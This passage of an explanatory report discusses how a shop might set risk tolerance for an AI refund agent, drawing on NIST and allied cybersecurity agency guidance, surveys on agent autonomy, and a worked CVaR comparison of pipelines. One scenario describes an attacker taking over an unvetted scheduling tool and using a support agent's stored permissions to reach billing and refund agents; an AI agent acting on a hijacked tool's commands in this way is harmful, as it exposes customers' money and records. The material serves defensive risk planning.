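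In the United States, NIST's voluntary framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Where no law or industry guideline sets one, NIST expects organisations to define a reasonable level themselves and says this level may change over time. If the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already happening, deployment should stop until the organisation can manage it. NIST also recommends weighing costs and benefits and consulting a broad set of interested parties, which for the shop would include customers.

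NIST is revising the framework. Its separate work on agent standards was at an early stage in spring 2026, according to Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards*.

The most cautious official advice comes from cybersecurity agencies. In May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the full guidance, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends that a person approve any high-impact action, and that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies advise putting resilience, reversibility and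 containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

In one of their scenarios, a company gives a customer support agent broad access when it starts up and adds a scheduling tool from another supplier without checking it properly. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the agent's stored permissions, and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The advice is more practical if the shop applies it to each action separately, because read literally it would rule out most refund agents. Customer records are sensitive, and payments can be hard to recover. An agent could look up an order and draft a reply on its own but need approval for a large payment. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which supports this approach, but they give no numbers for any of the three.

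The guidance isn't binding, but a court might consult it when deciding what a careful company would have done. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to build defensible records of how they reduced risk. The shop's records would include the pipelines it rejected and its reasons for choosing the cap.

### What companies do in practice

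Companies rarely publish the levels of risk they accept, but surveys show how much they let agents do alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, about whether organisations let agents change live software or systems based on automated tests, without human review. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 75% in July 2026 and 56% in August already allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year.

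The August figure consists of 32% that already allowed it and 24% that were building towards it. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The 19-point fall in a month should be treated with caution. August had only 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy autonomous agents, so random error alone could move the 56% by about nine points either way. The two surveys also had different respondents, all of them VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August and 44% in July. That change doesn't explain the fall, because the share among these decision-makers fell even further, from 88% to 61%. But the surveys can't show that companies in general became more cautious, or why.

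Of the August respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. This figure doesn't measure how often tested features fail, because a company with a hundred AI features has many more chances to see one fail than a company with two. But it suggests that deployers should expect some harm that their tests missed and leave room for it below the cap.

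Banks have been stricter about agents they don't control. Mills reports that JP Morgan Chase and Charles Schwab began blocking unauthorised third-party agents from customer accounts in October 2026, citing regulatory and liability concerns, while continuing to build their own agents. A bank can test and restrict its own agent, but it might bear the loss from someone else's agent without having any say in its design.

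### A procedure for the refund service

Suppose the shop sells expensive equipment and values a completed request at $400, mostly because customers who get a quick answer tend to buy again. It handles 10,000 requests a month and could choose a pipeline as follows:

1. **Rule out the intolerable.** The shop decides that it can't accept more than one exposure of customer records a year. A would cause about 600 and B about 120, so it rejects both. It keeps C and D after inspecting their permissions and confirming that neither can open records beyond the current order.
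2. **Set a cap before looking at test results.** The shop already lets its staff make goodwill payments of up to $500 without a manager's approval, so it sets the same limit for CVaR at α = 5%. C and D both meet it, at $40 and $400.
3. **Maximise success under the cap.** D completes 85% of requests and C completes 80%, so the shop provisionally chooses D.
4. **Check the average.** D earns 0.85 × $400 − $20 = $320 per request and C earns $318. Both are better than no agent, and D is slightly ahead.
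5. **Change the assumptions one at a time.** The shop repeats the earlier steps with other plausible figures.

| Changed assumption | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A completed request is worth $300 | C | C earns $238 per request and D earns $235 |
| The cap is $300 | C | D's CVaR is $400 |
| α is 1% | D | D's CVaR is still $400 |
| D loses $400 in 7% of runs, not 5% | C | D's earnings fall to $312 per request |
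| The shop accepts B's rate of records incidents and a cap of $1,000 | B | B completes 90% of requests and earns $328 |
| The same, but each incident also costs customers $30,000 | D | B's CVaR rises to $1,196 |

The fourth row shows why the shop needs to check the average as well as the cap. At α = 5%, D's CVaR is $400 whether it loses money in 5% of runs or 50%, because the worst 5% of runs all lose $400 in either case.

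B becomes an option again only if the shop changes what it regards as intolerable, and A remains ruled out even then. The choice between C and D is much closer, because it reverses if a completed request is worth less than $360, and the shop can only guess how many customers come back because of a quick refund. The shop could therefore follow the agencies' advice to expand an agent's autonomy gradually, by starting with C, recording whether customers whose requests failed went on to buy less, and switching to D only if a completed request turned out to be worth clearly more than $360.
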